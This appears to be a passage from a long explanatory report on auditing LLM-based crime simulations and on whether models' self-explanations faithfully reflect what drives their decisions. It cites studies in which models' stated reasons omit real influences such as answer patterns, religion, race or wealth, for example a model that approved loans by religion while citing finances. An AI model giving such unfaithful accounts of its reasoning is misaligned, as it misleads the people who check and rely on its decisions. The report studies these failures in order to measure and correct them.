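In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues documented such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They showed models a series of multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to choose (A) on the next question even when it was wrong, and their explanations supported the choice without mentioning the pattern. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues altered models' written reasoning, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others.

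More recent evidence is kinder to explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reasoned that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models questions such as whether a patient with certain symptoms has heart disease. Five models, four of them also among the 18, served as predictors. They saw the answer and then had to predict the answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two features, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is

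normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%, which is 34.7% of the possible improvement (the normalised gain). Across the 18 models, this gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, so the result doesn't depend on the reasoning always coming first. More reasoning before the answer helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 slightly but didn't help GPT-5.2.

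This is good evidence that explanations contain useful information about a model's behaviour, but most of that information doesn't seem to come from the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Averaged within each of five model families, the gain was 30.2% to 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 28.0% to 33.2% with the substitutes, about nine-tenths as large. The models' own explanations had a small advantage, 1.7 to 4.3 points, in all five families.

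The size of the benefit also depends on the predictor. Explanations raised the accuracy of the two best predictors by about five percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other three. Without an explanation, the predictors predicted too often that the answer would change, and the explanations partly corrected this.

Within these averages, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

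Moral dilemmas like this one had the lowest average gain, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes. The explanations made predictions about dilemmas worse for all four Gemma 3 models. A decision to rob somebody is also morally charged, so the 6.0% figure may be more relevant to CrimeMind, though Mayne and colleagues didn't test simulated offenders.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested a different kind of statement, a model's report of its own state. Four leading models from late 2025 had to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt. With each action, they rated their discomfort from 1 to 7. They could use a tool that supposedly cleared "processing strain" but had no effect on the task. After they used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although no run succeeded.

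Szeider calls this a failure of *semantic invariance*, because the reports changed when only the wording around the task had changed. A tool with a neutral description lowered the ratings less in all four models, though for GPT-5.1 the difference could be due to chance. Telling the models to ignore the tool's language didn't remove the effect in Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4. Szeider acknowledges that the description may have changed something inside the models, which they then reported accurately, much as a sugar pill can reduce a patient's pain. Even so, the ratings didn't reflect how the task was going. A simulated offender's stated fear of arrest could likewise rise because the prompt calls a patrol "high-visibility", even if the number of officers on the street stays the same.

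The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), whose first author works partly at the Dutch police's AI lab, describes models' explanations as highly plausible and "questionably faithful". It also argues that models have no access to the processes that generate their answers. That seems too strong, given the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for a model's own explanations. The paper has stronger grounds for warning that people often find an explanation persuasive even when the answer is wrong, and that technical language may convince a layperson where an expert would spot the flaw.

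They also criticise the usual tests of faithfulness. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, or change its answer because of a missing comma, so a single changed decision doesn't prove that the edited fact mattered. They still think explanations can be useful as arguments for people to examine, but conclude that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. A police chief would therefore treat an agent's remark about patrols as an idea to test.

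These findings are compatible because explanations can be informative on average and still wrong in many individual cases. Suppose an offender declines to commit a robbery in 100 hypothetical encounters and cites the patrol each time. When the researcher removes the officers and reruns the encounters, the offender commits the robbery in 60 and still declines in 40. An observer who believed the explanations would predict 60 of the new decisions correctly, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. The normalised gain is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 20%, which is within the range that Mayne and colleagues found. A police chief who counted all 100 explanations as robberies prevented by the patrol would overcount by 40.

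The same explanations could still help with prediction even if they left out an influence, as in Turpin's experiments, or changed with suggestive wording, as in Szeider's.

### Asking the model about its own agents

A researcher might skip the individual explanations and ask the model which kinds of people would respond to a policy. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to this kind of general question with how their agents played the Trust Game. In this game, a player receives $10 and chooses how much to send to a partner. The amount sent is tripled, and the partner decides how much to give back. The researchers asked three models how traits such as age and education affect the amount people send, then had the same models play the game as 50 different personas.

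The models' stated beliefs often didn't match their agents' behaviour. When Llama 3.1 70B ranked levels of education by how much people would send, its ranking correlated at −0.6 with the behaviour of its own agents. All three models also greatly overestimated the importance of openness to experience, a personality trait. When asked for dollar amounts, they attributed over 50 percentage points more of the variation to openness than it explained in the game.

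Putting a model's own beliefs into the agents' prompts improved the agreement in two Llama models, but in Gemma 2 27B the correlation fell from 0.4 to about zero. The models are old, and a ranking of only a few categories can change a lot by chance. Still, a model's opinion may not describe how its own agents behave, so someone who wants to know whether patrols in a simulation deter young offenders more than older ones should count the robberies each group commits rather than ask the model.

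### People misreport their reasons too

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a similar problem in people. In one of their studies, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the causes of their choices, so they infer a likely cause from common beliefs about why people do things.

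People's errors about their own reasons closely resemble those of the models that favoured answer (A). Human error is a reason to trust interviews less, but it doesn't make agents' explanations more reliable, even if an agent with mistaken reasons is arguably realistic. A convicted robber who tells an interviewer that the police put him off may be mistaken, so criminologists also check whether robberies fell where the police went. But his account at least comes from one of the people whose behaviour the patrol is meant to change.

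A model's mistakes may also differ from people's. Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, asked 94 Indian women how likely they were to buy each of three sunscreens, and why. Adding the reasons to information about the women and the products reduced the average error in predicting their ratings from 0.86 to 0.63 points on a five-point scale. The researchers then had a language model guess the reasons without seeing the women's answers, and tested its guesses on 30 difficult cases.

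| Reasons used for the prediction | Average error in the rating |
|---|---|
| The women's own | 1.28 |
| None | 1.76 |
| Other women's, assigned at random | 1.85 |
| The language model's | 2.28 |

The simulated reasons were worse than none. They often sounded plausible but tended to repeat the product's selling points, including ones the woman had rejected. The study is small, and the researchers chose the 30 cases because they were difficult. The women also wrote their reasons after giving their ratings, so they may have been justifying the ratings in the way Nisbett and Wilson described. The women's reasons helped with prediction, but that doesn't prove the reasons caused the ratings.

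The list of factors in CrimeMind's prompt could have the same effect as the selling points. A simulated offender may say it held back because of the two officers when it cites them only because the prompt mentions them. A real offender might have held back for a reason that isn't on the list, such as the student reminding him of his sister.

If agents gave the same reasons as real offenders, that wouldn't show that those reasons drove the agents' decisions either. If Nisbett and Wilson are right, an interviewed robber may be repeating the common belief that police deter crime, which also appears many times in a language model's training text. The robber and the agent could then give the same reason even if it caused neither decision.

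## How can the real drivers of a decision be measured?

A researcher can test whether patrols affect a simulated offender's decision by changing only the number of officers in the prompt. If the decision changes, the researcher can then check whether the agent's stated reason mentions the police.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested 75 language models this way by inserting single words into questions. One question described an older man sweeping the ground while somebody else entered a building, and the model had to judge whether the man was outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger version of CrimeMind's default model, was almost certain that the description didn't give enough information to tell. When the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model put the probability that he was outdoors at 94%. It gave the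 sweeping as its reason and didn't mention "greyish", the word that had changed its answer.

The test uses two yes-or-no measures. *Influence* is 1 if changing the input changes the decision and 0 if it doesn't. *Mention* is 1 if the stated reason cites that input and 0 if it doesn't. Siegel and colleagues calculate the correlation between the two over many pairs of prompts and call it the *Phi-CCT* (for "correlational counterfactual test"). A value of 1 means that the reasons mention the input exactly when it influences the decision, while 0 means that a mention carries no information about whether the input had any influence.

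### An audit of 1,000 encounters

Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 encounters from the simulation and runs each one with two officers in the prompt and again with six. The agent's decision changes in 200 pairs. The reason it gives in the six-officer run mentions police in 700 pairs, and 160 pairs show both.

| | Reason mentions police | Reason doesn't mention police | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision changes | 160 | 40 | 200 |
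| Decision stays the same | 540 | 260 | 800 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

To get the correlation, multiply the two cells where influence and mention agree, subtract the product of the other two, and divide by the square root of the four totals multiplied together:

Phi-CCT = (160 × 260 − 40 × 540) / √(200 × 800 × 700 × 300) ≈ 0.11

The agents' reasons mention police in 80% of the cases where the number of officers mattered and in 67.5% of the cases where it didn't. A mention of police therefore raises the estimated chance that the number of officers mattered only from 20% to 23% (160 out of 700 cases).

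Measures that count only omissions would make these explanations look much better. An older test covers only the 200 changed decisions and gives 80%. One of the scores in *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) counts a pair as a failure only if the decision changes and the explanation leaves out the cause. Only 40 of the 1,000 pairs fail, so the audit scores 96%. An agent that copied its whole prompt into every explanation would score 100% on both measures.

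Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, proposed using a correlation for this reason and found a real case much like the invented one. Llama 2 70B answered common-sense questions and then explained its answers. The explanations mentioned about 76% of the inserted words that had changed an answer. But the correlation was only 0.08, because the explanations repeated much of the question and so mentioned most inserted words, whether or not they had changed an answer.

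The correlation has a weakness too, because it depends on how often the input changes a decision. If the officers changed only 1% of decisions and the two mention rates stayed at 80% and 67.5%, the correlation would fall from 0.11 to 0.03. The researcher should therefore report both mention rates alongside the correlation.

The result also depends on what counts as a mention. Zeng and colleagues instruct the model to include "the factors considered" in its reasoning, so a CrimeMind agent may list the officers just to be complete. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts a factor only if the model uses it to justify the decision, not if it merely repeats the input. Under this rule, "there are two officers in the area" isn't a mention, but "two officers make arrest likely" is.

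In one study, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified the applicant as a member of a minority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it described the debts as a decisive problem when rejecting one and as outweighed by good credit when approving the other.

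### Decisions that would have changed anyway

Some of the 200 changes may be unrelated to the police. If the model predicts a robbery half the time regardless of the number of officers, two single runs will give different predictions half the time.

To measure this, the researcher runs the same six-officer prompt twice for each encounter. If the two runs disagree in 100 of the 1,000 encounters, about half of the 200 changes are probably random. Suppose the reasons mention police in 67.5% of those random changes, the same rate as when the decision stays the same. Then they mention police in about 92 of the other 100 changes. In this example, the officers would affect the decision half as often as the audit suggested, but the reasons would mention them in over 90% of the cases where they did.

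If the model always chooses its most likely word, most of the randomness disappears, but a change in the probability of a robbery from 49% to 51% would count as influence and a change from 1% to 49% would not. Comparing the probabilities themselves is better. This is easy with CrimeMind's default model, because anyone can run it on their own computer and the verdict comes before the reasoning. The researcher can read the probability of "true" directly at the point where the model writes its verdict. If the reasoning comes first, the researcher has to sample many replies instead.

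Even a change in answers that exceeds random variation may come from the rewording of the prompt. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.9% of DeepSeek-R1's answers changed. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed 14.1%. In another experiment, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the random variation between identical prompts, but 12 of those 14 were no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

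The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the real edit, because rewording more of the prompt changed more answers in Yang and colleagues' tests. Replacing "2" with "6" changes one word in CrimeMind's long prompt, so a fair comparison would also change one word, perhaps "patrolling" to "patrol". This test is strict because a paraphrase can accidentally alter the meaning, so the officers may have a small effect even if the test doesn't detect one.

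The direction of the changes also matters. If 150 of the 200 changes are from robbery to no robbery and 50 go the other way, the extra officers reduce the robbery rate by ten percentage points. If the changes split evenly, the net effect is zero, although the audit still counts 200 cases of influence.

### Varying police, safety score and race together

An audit that changes one input at a time can miss an effect that depends on another input. For example, the model may respond to officers only on streets that look unsafe, in which case an audit on well-kept streets would find almost no effect. A *factorial design* avoids this by testing every combination of the chosen values.

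For CrimeMind, the researcher could use two or six officers, a safety score of 0.3 or 0.7, and a Black or white offender. That makes eight versions of each encounter. With 200 encounters and 20 replies to each version, the design needs 32,000 prompts, fewer than one full run of the simulation. These invented results show the share of replies that predict a robbery:

| | Score 0.3, white offender | Score 0.3, Black offender | Score 0.7, white offender | Score 0.7, Black offender |
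|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two officers | 36% | 44% | 10% | 14% |
| Six officers | 16% | 24% | 8% | 12% |

Averaged over the other inputs, four extra officers reduce predicted robberies by 11 percentage points, the higher safety score reduces them by 19, and changing the offender's race from white to Black raises them by six. The officers' effect depends on the safety score, which is called an *interaction*. They reduce predicted robberies by 20 points on the street with the low score and by two on the street with the higher score. If nine-tenths of the city's streets resemble the safer one, the officers' average effect across the city is only 3.8 points.

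The researcher would then compare these effects with the stated reasons. If race affects the agents' decisions but they cite police in 70% of their reasons and race in none, the explanations omit an influence that a city would want to know about.

Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026), in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?*, carried out an audit of this kind. Twelve models recommended one of five invented hotels, and the researchers independently randomised each hotel's guest rating, price, list position and several other features. A top rating raised a hotel's chance of being recommended by 31.6 percentage points, and a high price lowered it by 30. The features that the models named as reasons matched fairly well with the ones that affected their choices, with rank correlations from 0.59 to 0.85. But list position also affected their choices without being named as a reason, and the models cited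 the brand far more often than its tiny effect justified.

Some combinations of factors make no sense, such as a safety score of 0.7 beside a description of "visible neglect". Arcuschin and colleagues' automatic editing produced a loan applicant named Miguel Garcia with a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unlikely. In CrimeMind, it would be safer to take the score and the description from the same real street and change them together, as one factor called "appearance". The audit then can't separate the effect of the score from that of the description, but it tests conditions that could occur in the simulation.

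Setting each input independently also leaves out how one input affects beliefs about another. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) makes this point about surveys that randomise several features at once, and proposes an additional experiment to measure those beliefs. The omission matters for the number of officers, because a model may treat that number as a sign of danger.

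### Comparing explanations with measured effects

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a method that doesn't require the researcher to choose the factors in advance. A second language model, GPT-4o, lists the *concepts* in a question, such as a person's wealth or a patient's vital signs. It then rewrites the question to remove one concept or change its value. The researchers collect 50 replies to each version and measure how far the answers shift:

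causal effect = Σ p′ log(p′/p)

Here p is an answer's share of the replies to the original question, p′ is its share after the edit, and the sum is over all possible answers. If the share of replies that predict a robbery falls from 40% to 20%, the effect is about 0.09 with natural logarithms. When a concept has several alternative values, the method averages over them.

GPT-4o also judges how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation, across its concepts, between these rates and the causal effects. Because a question has only a few concepts, Matton and colleagues use a statistical model that pools information from similar ones across the dataset.

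They tested three models on 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams.

| Model | Faithfulness, stereotype questions | Faithfulness, medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

The uncertainty ranges are wide and overlap heavily, so we can't conclude from these scores that GPT-3.5 is the most faithful. In a much larger comparison, Siegel and colleagues found the opposite trend, with bigger models within each family scoring higher. Matton and colleagues' detailed examples are more informative than the ranking.

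In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asked for help with the measurements while the rich man checked the oven, and the model had to decide which of them was "generally incompetent". All three models nearly always answered that this couldn't be determined. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explained that the men's actions were ambiguous, but when the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both models often chose the man asking for help. The mention of wealth had made them cautious, probably because developers train models to avoid harmful judgements about social groups, but their explanations didn't reveal the influence of this training.

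The explanations also failed to reveal bias. When the researchers swapped the men's wealth, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to choose the man asking for help, who was now rich, but its explanations never gave wealth as a reason. Race in CrimeMind's prompt could make the model more willing to predict a robbery, or more reluctant to predict one by a Black offender, and the explanation might not mention race in either case.

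On the medical questions, the models' explanations sometimes misidentified the evidence that had affected their answers. In a case about a patient who had collapsed, removing her mental state on arrival changed Claude's answers more than removing any other concept. Yet its explanations never mentioned her mental state and always cited her vital signs, which had a much smaller effect.

The method depends on GPT-4o to edit the questions and judge the explanations, and GPT-4o sometimes makes mistakes. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated, because the model being tested may infer a missing concept from the others. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once, as the factorial design does.

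### Training a model to mention what matters

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, turned the audit into a training method. They inserted either a random word or a suggestion such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into a question and recorded whether the model's answer changed. The model then explained its answer and received a reward:

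reward = 1 if mention = influence, and 0 otherwise

The model earned a reward for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer, or for leaving out one that hadn't. The insertion had changed the answer in half the training examples, so always mentioning it would earn the reward only half the time. The model wrote 16 explanations for each prompt, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely.

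Cheah and colleagues trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. With random words, the Phi-CCT rose from near zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. In a balanced test, a model could score 0.54 by, for example, mentioning 77% of the words that mattered and 23% of those that didn't.

They also trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but their ordinary explanations still tended to leave out the influence. For suggestions about the answer, the paper reports the same scores for both types of training, 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. One pair of scores may be a copying error, so the random-word results are a safer guide.

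The improvement carried over to new sets of questions but hardly to new types of insertion. After training on random words, Llama scored only 0.18 on suggestions, and Qwen's training transferred even less. A model trained to mention the effect of inserted words might therefore still omit the effect of an offender's race. The trained models also wrote shorter explanations, which are less likely to include something irrelevant but may leave out useful context.

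Cheah and colleagues recorded each insertion's influence only once, before training began. Training can change a model's answers as well as its explanations, so an insertion that affected the answers at the start might no longer affect them at the end. A city that trained CrimeMind's model this way would have to repeat the audit and check the crime map again after training.

Models can also learn to report how much weight they give to several factors. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) describes training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices using randomly chosen weights, so that they couldn't guess the right report from general knowledge. The weights they reported had correlations of 0.54 and 0.50 with the ones they actually used, and training on accurate reports raised these to 0.74 and 0.75. But *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) points out that the models may be recalling learned facts about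 their own preferences rather than observing how they reach a decision. For an audit, this difference matters less than whether the reports stay accurate when the prompt changes.

### What the audit leaves open about people

A careful audit can show that, in a given set of encounters, raising the number of officers from two to six makes one version of one model predict fewer robberies. It can also show how often the model's explanations mention this effect, and neither result depends on trusting those explanations. But the audit doesn't show how the model gets from the number of officers to its prediction, and the results may not hold for another model or for prompts unlike the ones tested.

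It also can't show that real offenders respond to the same things. If a model predicts more robberies when the offender is Black, that result describes how the model behaves and isn't evidence about Black people.

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) repeated six published political studies, on topics such as immigration and housing, that each varied several factors at once. They replaced the participants with language-model agents that had the same demographic details and were shown the same options. The agents sometimes matched the direction of a factor's effect, but did poorly at matching its size and the differences between groups of people. Results also varied between models. Hung and colleagues chose cheaper models, so stronger ones might do better. But the published studies may have been in the models' training data,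 which would make the results look too good.

A researcher could show the eight versions of the Station Road encounter to people with robbery convictions and ask what they would have done. If the officers affected their answers and the safety score didn't, while the reverse was true for the model, the city would know not to rely on the model's advice about cleaning up the street. Agreement between their answers and the model's would be weaker evidence, because what people say about an imaginary robbery may differ from what they do on a real street.

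## What should be checked before a city acts on the results?

Suppose a consultant tells the police chief that six officers on Station Road instead of four would prevent three robberies a month, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.8 to 4.2. The interval reflects only the variation between simulation runs with different random seeds. It would be just as narrow if the result depended on the prompt's layout.

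### Would another model or layout give the same answer?

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should test whether a result survives reasonable changes to the simulation, and claim no more than those tests support. They call such a test a *robustness audit*. Their main example is again how a persona's presentation affects cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They described the same strategic player in a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. GPT-5.2 agents playing each other cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph.

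The table also completely changed how the agents played in one test, where the opponent always cooperated. Against that opponent, a player earns three points a round by cooperating and five by betraying. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points a round more than agents with the paragraph, so those with the table must have betrayed practically every time and those with the paragraph practically never.

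The format hardly mattered with DeepSeek-V3.2, so a team that tested only that model would have missed the problem. Changing how the prompt presented the earlier rounds had little effect on GPT-5.2, and this would have been hard to predict.

Zeng and colleagues tested eight language models in CrimeMind. On the stricter hotspot measure, the models found between 46% (GPT-4.1 Nano) and 56% (Llama 3 70B) of Chicago's real hotspots. They call this robust, but they compared the models only on the crime map. It is not known whether the 34% fall in the Dallas experiment would hold with a different model. Models that agree on one outcome may also disagree on another. In Law in Silico, the two models that differed almost fiftyfold on assault in Country A gave similar rates for theft, 1.0% and 1.2%.

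An audit for Station Road could combine three models with three versions of the prompt that contain the same facts. These invented results show the change in monthly robberies when the number of officers rises from four to six:

| | Original prompt | Facts in another order | Facts written as prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −3.0 | −2.7 | −0.6 |
| Model B | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Model C | −4.8 | −4.5 | −3.9 |

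Robberies fall in all nine versions, but the size of the fall varies eightfold. Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" that labels each claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. Here, "extra officers reduce simulated robberies" is robust within the tested versions, while "extra officers prevent three robberies" is implementation-sensitive. If the patrol is worth its cost only when it prevents at least two robberies a month, the chief can't decide from this table.

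Some changes to a simulation should alter its result. In a simulated social network of 100 agents, Ye and colleagues slightly increased the number of links between like-minded agents at the start, and the share of interactions between like-minded agents rose from 46% to 54%. That difference shows where the finding applies and isn't a fault in the simulation. The same would be true if a patrol had a different effect on a busy street than on an empty one.

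Thirty pairs of CrimeMind runs take about 180 hours, so running nine versions one after another would take more than two months. This is the usual objection to testing them all. Ye and colleagues reply that the audit should be strictest for policy claims and can be light for exploratory work. A researcher can also save time by trying all nine versions on a few hundred frozen encounters, then simulating the whole city only for the versions whose results differ most.

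Commercial models pose a further problem because companies add hidden instructions to them and update them without notice, as Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) point out in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*. An audit from March may therefore not describe the model that the city uses in September. The city can avoid this by using a saved copy of an open model, such as CrimeMind's default.

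Even nine matching results wouldn't show that the estimated effect is accurate. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they may all overestimate how well patrols work.

### Offenders who are too alike

Simulated offenders may vary much less than real ones in how easily the police deter them, because training rewards a language model for predicting common expressions and gives it little reason to reproduce rare ones. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call the result an "average persona". In their example, players of a game pick a number and try to come closest to two-thirds of the average choice. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human answers, 33, 50 and 66, but chose the numbers between them far less often than people did.

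Giving agents varied personas doesn't guarantee that their behaviour will vary. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 simulation studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen made some comparison with real data or published findings, and all fourteen checked averages. Only nine checked how much the agents' behaviour varied, and seven of those found that it varied less than people's does.

To see how this could affect a patrol test, suppose that each of 100 offenders holds back once a certain number of officers is on the street. In the real town, ten offenders need one officer, ten need two, and so on up to ten officers. In the simulation, fifty need five officers and fifty need six. The average number needed is 5.5 in both.

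| Officers | Real offenders who still rob | Simulated offenders who still rob |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 100 |
| 6 | 40 | 0 |
| 8 | 20 | 0 |

Going from four officers to six deters 20 real offenders but all 100 simulated ones. Going from six to eight deters another 20 real offenders but no more simulated ones. Because the simulated offenders vary too little, the simulation can make adding officers look far more effective than it is or completely ineffective, depending on how many officers the city starts with.

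The simulation could also distort the effect of arrests if all its offenders are equally active. Arresting the ten most active offenders would then do little more than arresting ten at random, whereas catching the most active offenders helps a lot when a few people commit a large share of the robberies.

Wu and colleagues think simulations with too little variety can still support claims about broad patterns, as long as their averages match human ones. They advise against claims about exact proportions or individual agents. By that standard, "crime falls when patrols increase" might be acceptable, but "crime falls by 34%" would not. Before relying on a percentage, a city could compare how crimes were distributed among the simulated offenders with what criminologists know about real ones.

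### Can a well-behaved model play a robber?

Developers train language models to be helpful and harmless, which may make them poor at playing people who are neither. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. Language models then listed every lapse from the character and graded it from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score was

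S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1M + 0.15T

where D is the sum of the grades, M is the worst single grade and T is the number of times the character spoke.

| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains | 2.62 |

Scores fall consistently but fairly modestly from paragons to villains. Each point in D lowers the score by 0.5, so the gap amounts to about one extra minor lapse per character. The largest drop comes at the egoists, who put their own interests first without particularly wanting to hurt anyone. Someone who robs for money probably has more in common with them than with a sadistic king from a fantasy novel. Models often replaced a villain's subtle manipulation with crude aggression.

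These were characters from fiction, and the graders were language models, which may also struggle to recognise a well-played villain. CrimeMind's criminologist prompt may avoid some of the problem because the model doesn't have to play the criminal, but Yi and colleagues didn't test that kind of prompt.

If a model plays offenders poorly, the simulation could overestimate or underestimate deterrence. If simulated offenders commit only two robberies a month on a street that really has twelve, a simulated patrol can prevent at most two. If they are reluctant to offend, a single officer may be enough to stop them all. If they are crudely aggressive, they might ignore the police. Safety training doesn't reliably lead to too little simulated crime, since one model's agents committed many bottle attacks in Law in Silico.

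A simple check is to simulate encounters with an easy victim and no police. If offenders hardly ever commit the crime, or always do, the simulation isn't ready to test patrols.

### When the crime map follows the police

Zeng and colleagues treat cities' incident records as an accurate record of crime. But a crime enters those records only if somebody reports it or an officer discovers it, and officers discover more crimes where there are more officers.

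Suppose North and South each have 100 crimes a month. Residents report 20 in each area, and every officer discovers another five. To isolate the effect of recording, assume patrols deter nobody. The city has ten officers, six in North and four in South. Each month, analysts adjust their simulation to fit the latest records, and the city moves one officer to the area with more predicted crime.

| Month | Officers in North | Officers in South | Recorded in North | Recorded in South |
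|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 50 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 55 | 35 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 65 | 25 |

By the fourth month, North appears to have 2.6 times as much crime as South, although only the patrols have changed. A simulation that correctly showed equal crime would look less accurate every month, and the analysts would probably discard it.

How bad this gets depends on the rule for assigning officers. If the city assigned them in proportion to recorded crime, North would have 5.6 officers in the second month, and the gap would shrink, because residents' reports don't depend on patrols. If officers discovered all the recorded crime, the original six-to-four split would continue indefinitely. The effect also depends on the type of crime, because robbery victims often call the police themselves, whereas officers usually discover drug possession by searching somebody.

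Changes in recording can also hide a real deterrent effect. Suppose extra patrols reduce crime in North from 100 to 90 but raise the share that police record from 50% to 55%. Police would record 50 crimes before the change and 49.5 after, and a model fitted to those records would estimate that patrols have almost no effect.

In CrimeMind's Dallas experiment, officers go where simulated crime is high, so the program doesn't contain this loop. The loop would arise if researchers chose the prompt or model that best matched police records, the city acted on the results, and researchers then tested the simulation against the next year's records.

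Poor crime records can also be used to excuse a poor simulation. In Law in Silico's Country D, a developing country, 41% of the agents attacked somebody with one model and 2.2% with the other, while the official assault rate was 0.03%. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to crimes that never reach the records there. Many crimes probably do go unrecorded, but two simulated rates that differ almost twentyfold can't both be right. And if a match with the records counts as success while a mismatch counts as proof that the records are bad, no result can count against the simulation.

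A city should compare the simulation's results with data that depend less on where officers patrol, such as victim surveys, ambulance records or residents' emergency calls.

### Race in the prompt

CrimeMind draws simulated offenders' characteristics, including the race stated in the prompt, from each area's census figures, so areas with more Black residents get more simulated Black offenders.

Even a small racial bias in the model could put an area on a list of hotspots. Suppose the model predicts a robbery in 24% of encounters with Black offenders and 20% of otherwise identical encounters with white ones. The simulation would produce 23.2 robberies per 100 encounters in an area where 80% of offenders are Black, and 20.8 in an area where 20% are. The first area would have about 12% more robberies purely because of the race given in the prompt.

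If past treatment by police matters, researchers can include that treatment instead of race, such as how often the police stopped this person last year. One could argue for keeping race because police treat people differently, so it may affect how someone reacts to a patrol, but CrimeMind's prompt doesn't present it that way.

Deleting the race field is sensible but won't remove every effect of race. In a segregated city, a home address and an area's poverty ratio reveal a good deal about residents' race. Researchers should keep the offenders' race in a separate file that the model never receives, and use it to check who the simulated police arrest. This check matters in the Dallas experiment because its arrest rule removes the most active offenders, and a biased model would make some groups look more active.

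Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, argue that better data alone can't solve this, because past discrimination also shaped the records used to check the model. They add that a discriminatory result looks more legitimate when it comes from a technical system than when an official openly chooses it. A councillor who would object to "more police for Black neighbourhoods" may accept a ranked list of census areas that has the same effect.

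### Does the mechanism have to be plausible?

Many researchers defend these simulations as exploratory tools. Wu and colleagues, for instance, think the simulations are mainly useful for finding social patterns and suggesting hypotheses. A simulation can serve that purpose without being accurate, because somebody will test the ideas later.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the parts of a simulation used to test interventions must correspond plausibly to the real causes of crime. They compare a purely predictive model to a barometer, which helps forecast the weather but doesn't cause it, so moving the needle won't stop the rain. Likewise, a simulation could reproduce a crime map because its model associates poor areas with crime, and this match wouldn't show what happens when officers arrive.

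They propose a scale with four levels, each of which adds something to the one before.

| Level | What the researchers add | Example for Station Road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A working simulation | Agents walk around and sometimes rob each other |
| 1 | A measurable pattern to reproduce | The simulation produces the real hotspots |
| 2 | A hypothesis linking its parts to real causes | The number of officers affects offenders by making arrest seem likely |
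| 3 | Evidence that bears on the hypothesis | Field data show how offenders respond to officers |

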